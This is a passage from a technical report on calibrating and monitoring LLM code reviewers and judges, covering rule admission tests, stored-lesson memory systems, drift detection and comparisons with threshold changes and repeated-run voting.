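Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm because it reflects only the difference between the number of verdicts a rule corrects and the number it spoils. In the null-check example, the broad rule corrected 30 verdicts and spoiled 20, while the narrow one corrected 27 and spoiled 2. Accuracy rises by 0.10 points with the broad rule and 0.25 with the narrow one. Both look like small improvements, and only the separate counts show that the broad rule makes the reviewer miss ten times as many real faults.

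*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often lessons stored from past tasks help an agent and how often they hurt it. *Gain* is how often the agent succeeds with the lessons on tasks it usually fails without them, and *regression* is how often it fails with them on tasks it usually solves without them.

An agent's results vary between runs, so some tasks will change from success to failure even if nothing is changed. Rerunning the agent without lessons gave a Regression of 9.7%. With lessons it was 6.5%, so the 6.5% alone can't show that the lessons broke anything.

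To find out what the lessons themselves had broken, Lee, Choi and colleagues took 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without lessons. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the runs and classified the causes:

| Cause of the failure | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was right, but the agent applied it outside its scope | 41 |
| The lesson was right and relevant, but the agent misused it | 45 |
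| The agent followed one lesson and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

A single model classified the failures, so some classifications may be wrong. The agent also wrote its own lessons, so the proportions could differ for a reviewer that gets its rules from a stronger model. Still, fewer than half of the 184 failures that involved a lesson came from a wrong lesson, and better labels and editing would not have prevented most of the others.

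Lee, Choi and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a record of the task it came from and tells the agent to consult the record when the lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failed task. Regression fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, and failures from wrong or misapplied lessons fell from 26 to 13. A team could similarly link each of its reviewer's rules to the code change that prompted it. The reviewer would have to read more for some items, and a small model might not notice when it needs to consult the change, whereas the agent in these experiments, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran at high reasoning effort.

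### Privileged Hindsight Distillation

The most complete admission test of this kind is in Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. The task is to judge research proposals, mainly in quantum computing, before anyone knows how the research will turn out. A model that they call the student scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, such as novelty and generality. It sees only the proposal and the literature available at the time. Its prompt improves in four steps:

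1. The student scores proposals with its current criteria and notes.
2. An analyser compares the scores with reference labels and collects the large or recurring errors.
3. A teacher reads the errors along with later evidence, such as the finished paper, its citations and what other researchers said about it. It then revises the student's criteria, rules or notes.
4. The revision has to pass a check for leaked information and a test on held-out proposals. Otherwise the student keeps its old instructions.

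The check for leaks is needed whenever the teacher has information the student lacks. The teacher may have evidence that a proposal's experiments later succeeded, but it isn't allowed to write "score this one highly" or a rule that depends on future citations. It can require a claim of novelty to include a comparison with named earlier work, because the student can check for one. The screening also rejects rules that apply almost entirely to a single paper. In code review, it would reject the rule "fail changes that break the integration tests" if the reviewer never sees those tests run.

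For the criterion scores, a revision must reduce the average error by more than 0.01, spoil no more than 5% of the previously correct judgements, and correct more judgements than it spoils. The student also learns to predict which of two proposals a panel of judges preferred, and there a revision has to pass McNemar's test. This test counts only the cases where the verdict changed, and a revision passes if its corrections outnumber its new errors by more than chance would explain. Under the exact version of the test, six corrections and no new errors are enough at the usual 5% level, but twelve corrections and four new errors are not.

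These limits would need to change for a reviewer that sees mostly good items. The example reviewer is right on 9,360 items, so a rule could spoil 468 correct verdicts and stay within the 5% limit, even if all 468 were among the 480 faults the reviewer catches. A rule that discarded 95% of the reviewer's flags at random would correct about 494 verdicts and spoil 456, so it would meet both the 5% limit and the requirement for a net improvement. A team should set a separate limit on lost correct flags, such as 2% of those the reviewer now raises.

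Fan and colleagues tested four models as the student, each with and without the method. With it, the average error fell for all four, for example from 0.216 to 0.183 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.292 to 0.233 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The share of proposal pairs on which the student matched the panel in both reading orders rose from 66.7% to 83.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 56.7% to 66.7% for GPT-5.4-mini.

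They describe the teacher as better informed than the student, never as more capable. The method borrows from self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches a copy of itself that lacks it. The results are therefore evidence that a prompt can convey lessons learned in hindsight, but they don't show whether a weak reviewer can use rules written by a much stronger model.

With GPT-5.4-mini, Fan and colleagues also ran the procedure with a teacher that saw no later evidence. The average error still fell from 0.292 to 0.242, compared with 0.233 when the teacher saw that evidence. Most of the improvement in scoring therefore didn't depend on the teacher reading the later evidence, although the reference labels presumably still reflected it. The evidence seemed to matter more on pairs of proposals, where the student matched the panel on 53.3% without it and 66.7% with it. But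 all the reported percentages fit a test set of 30 pairs, which would make the difference only four pairs.

The reference labels came from language models with access to the later evidence, so these gains measure agreement with a better-informed model. The system used human judgements at a later stage, when it adapted to the preferences of seven quantum researchers. It added a personal rule only if the rule improved predictions of that researcher's earlier choices without making any correct prediction wrong. With these rules, a score weighted by the researchers' confidence rose from 0.679 to 0.693 on 70 held-out comparisons, a gain equivalent to about one comparison.

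### An admission test for a reviewer's rule

A team can combine these methods in a test of its own. For the null-check rule, it would need four groups of cases:

| Cases | Example | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original errors | The rejected flags where the reviewer can see what guarantees the value | No flag | The reviewer is ignoring the rule |
| New cases within the scope | A field that the constructor always sets before the line runs | No flag | The wording is too narrow, or the reviewer is copying the examples |
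| Lookalikes | The same code with the guarantee deleted, or with the check placed after the use | Flag | The reviewer is applying the rule too widely |
| Earlier successes | Real faults of every kind that the reviewer already catches | Flag | The rule interferes with other instructions |

The reviewer should judge every case under both the old prompt and the new one, with the live settings and all the other rules in place. The editor can easily create cases where the rule seems to apply but doesn't by changing a line or two of real code, and running the code will often confirm the label. The final test must use cases the editor hasn't seen.

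If the reviewer misapplies a rule, the stronger model can help find out why. The team gives it the same rule and code that the reviewer had. If the stronger model also misapplies the rule, the wording is probably at fault and the editor should narrow or clarify it. If only the reviewer gets the cases wrong, the rule probably requires reasoning that the reviewer can't do reliably, such as following a value along every path through a function. The editor could then replace "guarantees a non-null value on every path" with something easier to spot, such as a check in the lines directly above. That version would remove fewer false alarms, but the reviewer might be able to follow it.

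## What repeated rounds of correction do to a reviewer

An admission test compares a new prompt with the one it replaces. A team that runs the test every month can accept a small loss each time and never add up the losses. Other problems take time to appear. People start reacting to the reviewer's verdicts, the rule list grows, and the items and the models change.

### Rules that mostly silence the reviewer

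If a team grades only flags, every mistake it finds is a false alarm. The editor sees no missed problems, so its rules mostly make the reviewer flag less often. Suppose that in the 10,000-item example, each round of rules removes 30% of the remaining false flags and 5% of the remaining correct ones.

| Round | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Recall | Share of removed flags that were correct |
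|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 480 | 520 | 48% | 80% | |
| 1 | 456 | 364 | 56% | 76% | 13% |
| 2 | 433 | 255 | 63% | 72% | 17% |
| 3 | 412 | 178 | 70% | 69% | 22% |
| 4 | 391 | 125 | 76% | 65% | 28% |
| 5 | 371 | 87 | 81% | 62% | 34% |

An audit of flags would show precision rising from 48% to 81%. It would miss the fall in recall from 80% to 62% because it can't sample flags that the reviewer no longer raises, which is the verification bias described earlier.

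With each round, correct flags make up a larger share of those removed, because false flags run out faster. Under the time savings and losses assumed earlier, a flag is worth raising if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. The total saving rises from 8,400 minutes to about 15,900 after five rounds, but a sixth would lower it because 41% of the flags it removed would be correct. If catching a fault saved more than about 130 minutes instead of 60, the five rounds together would reduce the total saving.

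Limiting the loss in each round doesn't prevent this. If a team lets each round remove at most 2% of the correct flags, twelve monthly rounds can still take recall from 80% to 63%. The team should also limit the total loss since the start, which it can measure by keeping the original prompt and running it on current items. After the five rounds above, the original reviewer would raise 541 flags that the current one doesn't, 109 of them correct. By grading 100 of the 541, the team could estimate that loss to within about 40 flags. If it graded random unflagged items instead, it would need about 2,500 before the first round and another 2,500 after the last to have an 80% chance of detecting the same loss.

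The original prompt can't reveal faults that the reviewer has never caught. To find those, and to give the editor reasons to flag, the team has to grade some unflagged items. In the example, it takes about 75 grades to find one missed fault, compared with two to find a false alarm. A person should also check the missed faults that the grader reports, since many may be the grader's own mistakes, and rules based on those would add false alarms.

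*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system that keeps collecting human labels. Its judge checks short texts that explain recommendations to users. Each week, people label about 300 of these texts, drawn from those the judge passed, those sent out after revision and those the system dropped.

Another remedy is to reverse the pairing that Shahidi and colleagues require, so that with every new exception the editor also states what the reviewer should still flag. Suppose this made each round remove only 25% of the false flags, but also only 2% of the correct ones. After five rounds, precision would be 78% and recall 72%, which is better than 81% and 62% under the assumed costs. Pairing makes the prompt longer, and the editor needs real faults to base the second half of each rule on. It also doesn't help the reviewer catch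 faults it has always missed.

### When verdicts change the outcomes

Outcomes such as merged changes are independent labels only while nobody acts on the reviewer's verdicts. Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed this problem for predictive scores in fields such as medicine and credit in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). Suppose a high score indicates that a patient is likely to need emergency care, and a doctor prevents it by changing the treatment. The patient's record now combines signs of high risk with a good outcome. A new model trained on such records will rate similar patients as safe, and if it replaces the old one, their doctors will no longer get a warning. Liley and colleagues call this "naive updating" and show that repeating it may worsen actual performance even if the methods for fitting the model improve.

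A code reviewer can lose its best warnings in the same way. Suppose developers fix 300 of the 480 real faults that it flags and then merge the changes. If the team treats every merged change as good, those 300 warnings count as false alarms. Even if developers abandoned all the changes behind the other 180, measured precision would be only 18%. The editor would then write exceptions that suppress warnings that worked. Once the reviewer stops giving them, developers will merge the faulty code without noticing, and because merged code is labeled good, the reviewer's failure to flag it will count as correct.

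Counting a flag as correct when a developer acts on it creates the opposite error. Some developers will accept a harmless but unnecessary suggestion because accepting it is quicker than arguing. If they do this for 130 of the 520 false alarms, and act on every correct flag, measured precision will be 61% instead of the true 48%.

The best defence is to label the version the reviewer saw, for example by running tests on the code from before anyone responded to the flag. A grader should also judge that version without seeing the reviewer's verdict or the developer's response. If only later outcomes can provide labels, the team can hide the verdicts for a random share of items. In the example, hiding 5% of them would give about 50 flags with outcomes the verdict couldn't have influenced, but developers would get no warning of about 24 real faults. That may be acceptable for style problems but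 not for security holes.

In AutoRefine's experiments, Shahidi and colleagues recorded the coding agent's changes once and replayed them in every round, so a new prompt could not alter the changes under review. In live use, the changes can shift as programmers and coding agents learn what the reviewer flags. They also gain some influence over the review when its rules are drawn from text they wrote, such as their replies to flags.

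### A rule list that collapses or keeps growing

Each round also adds rules, and a model that rewrites the whole prompt to keep it short can lose lessons from earlier rounds. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of this loss. One is *brevity bias*, the tendency of prompt optimizers to converge on short, generic instructions. The paper cites work by Gao and colleagues in which repeatedly optimizing prompts for writing software tests kept producing near-identical advice, such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". For a code reviewer, the equivalent would be "flag only real problems", which contains nothing learned from the graded cases.

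*Context collapse* is a sudden loss of detail during a rewrite. Zhang and colleagues observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its whole list of lessons after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps to do chores such as splitting a bill. After 60 steps, the list was 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the list had shrunk to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no list at all. This single case doesn't show how often collapse happens, but a simple script can guard against it by blocking any write-back that makes the prompt much shorter until a person approves it.

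Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) avoids rewriting the whole list of lessons by storing each one as a separate item, with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. One model call does the task and marks which items were useful or misleading, another draws lessons from the result, and a third writes any new items. Ordinary software then merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates. On AppWorld's normal test set, the average of two success measures was 53.3% without lessons and 70.3% with the full method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the itemised updates with rewriting, the average fell to 56.9%. A team could easily store a reviewer's rules this way and then delete one bad rule without disturbing the rest.

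Itemised lists still depend on good feedback. In one of the tests, FiNER, a model sorts terms in financial documents into 139 types. When ACE built its list from training cases with the correct answers, accuracy on the test cases rose from 70.7% to 78.3%. When it learned during the test without seeing any answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues also told the model that draws lessons to give harmful ones at fixed intervals. Accuracy was 76.1% when it did so at every fifth step and 66.7% when it did so at every step. A list of rules can therefore tolerate occasional bad entries. A grader that repeats the same mistake for months is more like the model that gave harmful lessons at every step, at least for the kind of code it misjudges.

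ACE's main experiments used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in every role to rule out help from a stronger one. In a separate FiNER test, the stronger GPT-5.1 drew the lessons for DeepSeek, and accuracy was 78.5%, against 78.3% with DeepSeek alone. When a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, drew the lessons, accuracy still reached 76.6%. This is one of the few direct comparisons of weak and strong teachers, but the gap was small, since GPT-5.1 scores only 73.5% on the task by itself. The results also match the version of ACE that was given the correct answers, which left less for a stronger teacher to add.

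### Rules for one kind of case

Without rewriting, the list can grow too long. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) ran ACE on long streams of mixed tasks and found that the model didn't follow ACE's length limit, which was only an instruction in the prompt. With a limit of 80,000 tokens, the list passed 130,000 within 290 steps. On another benchmark, the prompts eventually exceeded the 200,000 tokens that the model could read, so it returned errors instead of answers. ACE was a rival to their own method, and some of its low scores had another cause. On a medical test, the scoring program took the first number in a reply as the diagnosis, and ACE's longer replies often began with a number from the patient's history. The list's growth doesn't depend on that scoring, however, and software should enforce any length limit.

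Cutting the list off at a fixed length doesn't solve the problem either. When Goel and colleagues tried this on a test of memory for long conversations, ACE scored 0.10 on the first 138 questions, compared with 0.20 without the limit. They suggest that the cuts removed lessons faster than new ones could replace them.

Their own method, RIZZ, sorts experience into branches, one for each family of tasks. A model labels each incoming task by what it requires and where it applies, such as completing a code snippet that uses the NumPy library, and software matches the label to an existing branch or creates a new one. After the agent answers, a scoring program called a verifier decides what the branch may store. Successful answers become examples and, in batches, the source of if-then rules. Serious failures become "common mistakes", which only the same branch can retrieve. Rules and examples can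 help in other branches, but how readily RIZZ retrieves a rule depends on its record. It multiplies the rule's similarity to the task by

$$1 + 0.3\,(H - A)$$

where $H$ and $A$ count how often the rule has helped and harmed, and keeps this factor between 0.3 and 3. A new rule has a factor of 1, while one that has harmed three times more often than it has helped drops to 0.3.

The main tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with no stronger model correcting it. Its average score rose from 0.637 to 0.706 on TRACE, a series of eight different tasks, and from 0.601 to 0.634 on StreamBench, where different tasks alternate. But the branches may have contributed little. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 TRACE cases, forcing everything into one branch lowered the score by 2.0 points, while withholding the verified memory lowered it by 6.6. Three runs of the same configuration on 720 cases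 differed by up to 1.5 points.

Branches also need enough cases. On DS-1000, a set of coding problems, RIZZ spread its experience over about forty branches, most with fewer than ten cases, and the score fell from 0.536 to 0.467. Merging branches by programming library didn't help. A team that grades 200 flags and splits its code into forty areas would have an average of five flags per area, too few to write or test a good rule. It is more practical to use a few broad divisions, such as database code and user interface code, along with general rules that apply to all of them.

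### Rules that expire

Some rules become outdated. An exception for a library that rejects null values is wrong once the team replaces the library. Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Sleep*, describe RSPM (Recursive Self-Pruning Memory), which makes rules expire unless new experience supports them. After every ten tasks, and whenever failures become more frequent, RSPM groups an agent's recent failures, turns each group into a short rule and deletes the original records. The strength of a rule then declines as

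$$P(t) = P_0\,\delta^{\lfloor (t - t_0)/W \rfloor}$$

where $P_0$ is its initial strength, $t_0$ its starting time, $W$ the length of a period and $\delta$ the fraction that remains after each period. RSPM retires a rule when its strength falls below a threshold. A rule that holds in three different contexts comes to cover a whole category of cases, and one that holds in five applies everywhere.

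RSPM correctly answered 72.8% of LoCoMo's questions about long conversations, 7.6 points more than a system that kept everything. Chauhan and colleagues also report a rise from 40.0% to 49.1% on software issues, but that result comes from a simulation of issue difficulty, so it is weak evidence that an agent would fix more issues.

RSPM's accuracy ended 19.5 points below the baseline on one LoCoMo conversation where the agent often made mistakes anyway. The failures triggered 21 rounds of pruning, which removed 43% of the stored memory. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the drop to their assumption that a memory involved in a failure had caused it, which doesn't hold when the task is simply hard. A reviewer's rule about timing errors between parallel processes could also fail often because those errors are hard to spot, and deleting the rule would not make them easier to spot.

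An exception may also expire because it works. If it suppresses false alarms, it leaves no flags to grade, so nothing reinforces it. When a rule reaches its expiry date, the team should therefore run the reviewer with and without it on recent items, and remove it only if the false alarms don't return without it. This works best if the team also keeps the graded cases behind each rule, which RSPM deletes. Cursor's Bugbot can also disable learned rules.

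### When the items change

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested repeated correction while the items changed. Theirs is one of the few experiments in which a much stronger model wrote instructions for weak judges. The editor was GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, and the judges were GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of the open-weight model Gemma 4. People supplied the labels, so GPT-5.4 did no grading.

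The judges scored online shopping conversations from 1 to 5. The reference score was the average of human ratings for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each run had 500 turns, with prompt updates after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of low-scoring and high-scoring turns. The table shows how much the updated prompts reduced the judge's average error compared with the initial prompt, using the median of three runs on one type of stream. A negative figure means that the error increased.

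| Judge | Method | Before the change | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Rewriting the criteria | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | GEPA, then choosing examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Rewriting the criteria | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4 | Choosing examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

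Rewriting the criteria gave the largest gains before the change and the largest losses after it. GPT-5.4-nano's error with the rewritten criteria rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points, while its error with the untouched prompt fell from roughly 0.88 to 0.59. The new items were therefore easier to judge with the untouched prompt than the old ones had been, which suggests that the rewritten criteria had become too specific to the old items. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this likely but say their experiments don't prove it. Across all stream types, all twelve combinations of judge and method they tested lost some of their advantage just after the change. By the end, all twelve were again better than the untouched prompt, though most had not regained their earlier lead.

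In these runs, each update used the items since the last update for learning and the batch before those for choosing between prompts, so neither step used older items. A team whose items vary with the season or the project should keep some older items in the set it uses to choose between prompts.

Updating sooner also reduced error. With rewritten criteria, the overall error was 0.53 on the fixed schedule and 0.47 when an update started as soon as the average error over the last 20 items reached 0.4. Starting updates this way took more of them. Every item in the experiment had a human label immediately, whereas a team that grades one item in a hundred would have to wait for 2,000 items to get 20 labels.

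### Fixed cases that show which part has changed

Li has the current grader re-score a fixed set of human-labelled cases at regular intervals to tell a change in the grader from a change in the product. Because the cases and labels stay the same, the grader has changed if its scores drift away from the labels.

The test has to run continuously without raising constant false alarms. Li compares a common method, which checks the latest cases for a significant difference at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, because each of the many checks was another chance to be wrong. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each re-scored case by

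$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i(q - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap between the grader's score and the human label, rescaled to between 0 and 1, $q$ is the average gap when monitoring began, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier cases. The stake grows if the grader becomes harsher, and the stake on a second bet with the opposite sign grows if it becomes more lenient. If the grader hasn't changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets, so raising an alarm at 100 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring runs.

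In Li's main test, the strong judge silently changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved its average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs with 200 fixed cases and one re-scoring for every five items, but in only 4 runs with 50 cases and one re-scoring for every twenty items. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it detected the change in 50 and 4 runs, respectively.

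With too few fixed cases, a team can also mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. When Li made the judge's scores artificially harsher, the smaller set reacted so slowly that the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The method never made this error with the larger set. In a write-back loop, a team that detects a change in the grader should stop adding rules until it has measured the new grader's error rates.

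Li uses the fixed cases only for the strong judge, but a team can run the reviewer on them too:

| What has changed | Reviewer's results on the fixed cases | Grader's results on the fixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| The items | Same | Same |
| The reviewer's model or prompt | Different | Same |
| The grader's model or prompt | Same | Different |

Running the reviewer on the fixed cases after each write-back would also show the slow loss of recall in the five-round example. If 200 of the cases contain typical faults, the reviewer would catch about 160 at the start and 124 after five rounds. These cases have to remain held out, or the reviewer will gradually fit them.

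Having the strong judge re-score 200 cases costs 31 cents at Li's prices for short texts, but $4,000 if each case is a thorough code review at $20. A team doing code review would therefore probably re-score monthly or when it suspects an update. Li also notes that if people's standards change, the comparison becomes less meaningful and the team has to refresh the set.

Fixed cases can't show how well the reviewer handles new kinds of item, so the weekly sample in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* includes extra items from new additions to the catalogue. At least three people label each sample, and the judge passes if its result falls within a band set by how much they differ. The band widens in weeks with hard items, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that also divide people, but a wider band makes a real decline harder to detect. During a large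 live trial, the judge stayed within the band every week and needed no correction, but the people reading the samples still found recurring failures that didn't show up in the agreement scores.

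## Controlled tests of calibration against simpler changes

A reviewer's score can rise after new rules are added to its prompt, even if the rules didn't make it a better reviewer. Developers may have used the test cases to choose the prompt, or the test labels may come from the same model that the rules were based on. Even if the improvement is real, a simpler change might have produced it.

### What a fair test needs

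A fair test starts with held-out cases, which play no part in choosing the prompt. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt optimizer built at Amazon Web Services that proposes edits, scores each new prompt on a validation set and keeps the best. In one experiment, Gemma 3 27B labelled the sentiment of short texts. Over three runs, its average accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the 300 validation cases, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on separate test cases, because the search had found prompts that happened to suit the validation cases.

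The labels also have to be independent of the grader, since judges can come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with people, as happened in Han and Kim's experiment. Labels from tests, outcomes or human verdicts contain errors too, but a rule that copies the grader's mistakes won't automatically score well against those labels.

Finally, the new prompt has to outperform simpler changes. If the reviewer gives scores, the simplest change is to move the threshold. A rule that raises precision and lowers recall may only have made the reviewer stricter, so the old prompt's threshold should be adjusted before the two prompts are compared.

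Another option is to run the reviewer several times and average its scores or take a majority vote. Suppose that in the 10,000-item example, 400 of the 520 false alarms are on good items that the reviewer flags every time. The other 120 come from 1,200 good items that it flags one time in ten. With three runs and a majority vote, it flags each of those 1,200 with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

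which leaves about 34 false alarms of this kind instead of 120. If the correct flags are stable, precision rises from 48% to 52.5%, but the reviewer makes three times as many calls. More runs would never remove the other 400, which is where a rule can help. Voting can also lose real faults, because a fault that the reviewer catches in 40% of runs wins a majority of three only 35% of the time.

A third option is a generic rewrite, in which a model improves the prompt without seeing any of the reviewer's errors. If this works as well as the rules, the team didn't need to pay for grading.

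### Calibration against a moved threshold

Shahidi and colleagues tested AutoRefine on code changes labeled by hidden tests, comparing the calibrated prompt with the old prompt at a new threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 579 programming tasks. After dropping empty attempts, the researchers had 417 code changes, of which 353 passed the tests and 64 failed. The final measurement used 85 changes, including 13 failures, that had played no part in writing or choosing prompts.

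The reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, could compare each change with the one engineers had shipped for the same task, an advantage few live reviewers have. Shahidi and colleagues calibrated two versions of the reviewer. One scores five weighted checks and compares the total with a threshold, while the other returns only pass or fail.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Good changes wrongly flagged | Scott's pi |
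|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, original prompt | 0.42 | 0.50 | 11% | 0.36 |
| Scoring, original prompt, threshold fitted to training cases | 0.35 | 0.69 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Scoring, calibrated prompt | 0.68 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.60 |
| Pass/fail, original prompt | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, calibrated prompt | 0.53 | 0.73 | 10% | 0.54 |

Calibration improved both precision and recall for the scoring reviewer, which on a test set of this size means about two more failures caught and four or five fewer false alarms. Moving the threshold with the original prompt didn't achieve this. The fitted threshold caught slightly more failures than the calibrated prompt but wrongly flagged four times as many good changes. Even the threshold that worked best on the test cases, which a team couldn't know in advance, gave a pi of only 0.42. The new prompt must therefore have affected which code changes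 got low scores, as well as how strict the reviewer was.

The pass/fail reviewer rarely failed anything with its original prompt. Calibration made it flag more, but less precisely. In its single run, the calibrated version caught every failure the original had caught and three or four more, but false alarms rose from about one to about seven. The additional flags were therefore right between a third and two fifths of the time. Under the costs assumed earlier, a flag has to be right 37.5% of the time to be worth raising, so the change roughly broke even, although pi rose from 0.46 to 0.54.

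The loop is designed to raise pi, which can mean more flags or fewer, depending on how the reviewer starts out. A team that cares mainly about precision should make it an explicit target. The team should also try different output formats first. Of the five versions in the table, the uncalibrated pass/fail reviewer had the highest precision. Switching to it from the scoring reviewer requires no labels, but lowers recall from 0.50 to 0.38.

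The evidence for the scoring reviewer is fairly strong for such a small test. Shahidi and colleagues had it judge the test set three times with each prompt. Each time, the calibrated prompt's pi was 0.27 to 0.30 higher than the fitted threshold's, and the 95% interval excluded zero. But they ran the calibration loop only once for each reviewer, so these repeated judgments don't show whether a second run would have found an equally good prompt. With only 13 failures, each one changes recall by almost 8 percentage points.

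Shahidi and colleagues didn't compare calibration with a majority vote or a generic rewrite. The calibrated scoring reviewer's results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.018 in pi, but we can't tell from this how much voting would have helped the original prompt.

The gain also depended on whether the reviewer could see the shipped change for comparison. Without it, calibration raised pi only from −0.08 to 0.35. The 0.35 is probably optimistic because it comes from the validation set used to choose the prompt.

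### Recalibrating a live reviewer

Shahidi and colleagues also recalibrated a reviewer that was already in use, which checked changes by the agent mentioned earlier that speeds up programs. The reviewer's old prompt dated from a previous version of that agent's workflow. The labels were again merge decisions. The loop learned from 125 changes, minus 19 that the grader set aside, and used 27 more to select a prompt.

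| Changes | Abandoned changes flagged, old and new prompt | Merged changes flagged, old and new prompt | Pi, old and new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 current test changes | 4 and 5, out of 9 | 2 and 0, out of 8 | 0.16 and 0.51 |
| The same 17 plus 26 selection changes | 11 and 12, out of 23 | 8 and 2, out of 20 | 0.07 and 0.38 |
| 16 older test changes | 6 and 3, out of 8 | 2 and 3, out of 8 | 0.50 and −0.02 |

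On the 17 current test changes, the rise in pi corresponds to a net gain of three correct verdicts. The 95% interval for the rise is 0.00 to 0.74, so it could be negligible or very large. The interval on 43 changes is narrower, 0.03 to 0.61, but 26 of those changes were used to select the prompt.

If every abandoned change counts as faulty, the table shows that the reviewer's precision on the 43 changes rose from 58% (11 of 19 flags correct) to 86% (12 of 14). Almost all of the improvement came from flagging fewer good changes. The team wanted this because its target was to pass at least 90% of the changes that engineers would merge. The reviewer still missed nearly half of the abandoned changes.

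The old prompt did better on the 16 older changes. Twelve of those came from three optimization workflows that account for only 3 of the 17 current changes. Over all 33 test changes, the old prompt gave 22 correct verdicts and the new one 21. The new prompt suited the agent's current work better but was not more accurate overall. A team whose changes still include some of the older kind could get fewer correct verdicts by adopting it.

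The labels might have been contaminated, because the people deciding which drafts to abandon could see the old reviewer's verdicts for part of the period. Their decisions would tend to agree with the old prompt and make the new one look worse. Shahidi and colleagues checked the 36 current changes from before the verdicts became visible. Pi rose from 0.05 to 0.44 on these, a slightly larger increase than on all 43. The 16 older changes also date from before the verdicts were visible, so contamination can't explain why the old prompt did better on them.

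Shahidi and colleagues do not report comparing the new instructions with a new threshold for this reviewer. The reviewer's main problem was that it flagged too many merged changes, and a more lenient threshold might have fixed part of that. Their results are therefore useful evidence about how the two complete reviewers compare, but they isolate the effect of the new instructions less well than the experiment with hidden tests does.

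### Running a cheap judge eight times

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) compared written criteria with averaging for strong and cheap judges. They used 1,753 questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2, each with four answers, one of which the benchmark labels as correct. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the correct one got the highest score. This test measures accuracy in choosing an answer and does not measure the precision of flags.

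Lail and Markham gave the judge criteria, adding one sentence for each of the five types of question. The sentence for mathematics told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning and the final answer were correct. They wrote these sentences before collecting any results, without a grader to find errors or an editor to learn from them. They also tried averaging eight runs of the same judge, with reasoning turned off throughout.

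| Judge | One run | Eight runs | Eight runs with criteria | Cost of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | not reported | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not reported | 84.8% | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The last column gives the cost relative to one run of GPT-5.4. Eight runs cost about five times as much as one, because the provider charges for the input only once. Eight runs of the mini model therefore cost only slightly more than one run of the full model, and they were far more accurate. Most of the gain came from the first three runs.

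However, the scoring rule counts a tie for the highest score as a failure, so it exaggerates how much averaging would help a code reviewer that passes or fails single items and has no ties to break. With one run, GPT-5.4 produced ties on 20.4% of questions. Averaging eight whole-number scores cut this to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, and the judge had picked between them at random, accuracy would have been about 82% with one run and 84% with eight, a gain of 2 points instead of 10. That is the extreme case, so the real benefit lies between those two figures.

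The criteria added 3.0 points to GPT-5.4 with one run and 2.1 with eight, at almost no cost. But the same sentence affected other models differently. On mathematics questions with one run, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 61.2% to 73.2% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight runs, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. There were only 183 mathematics questions, but a drop of almost 14 points is well outside the margin of error. A team that changes its reviewer's model can't assume that a rule that helped the old model will help the new one.

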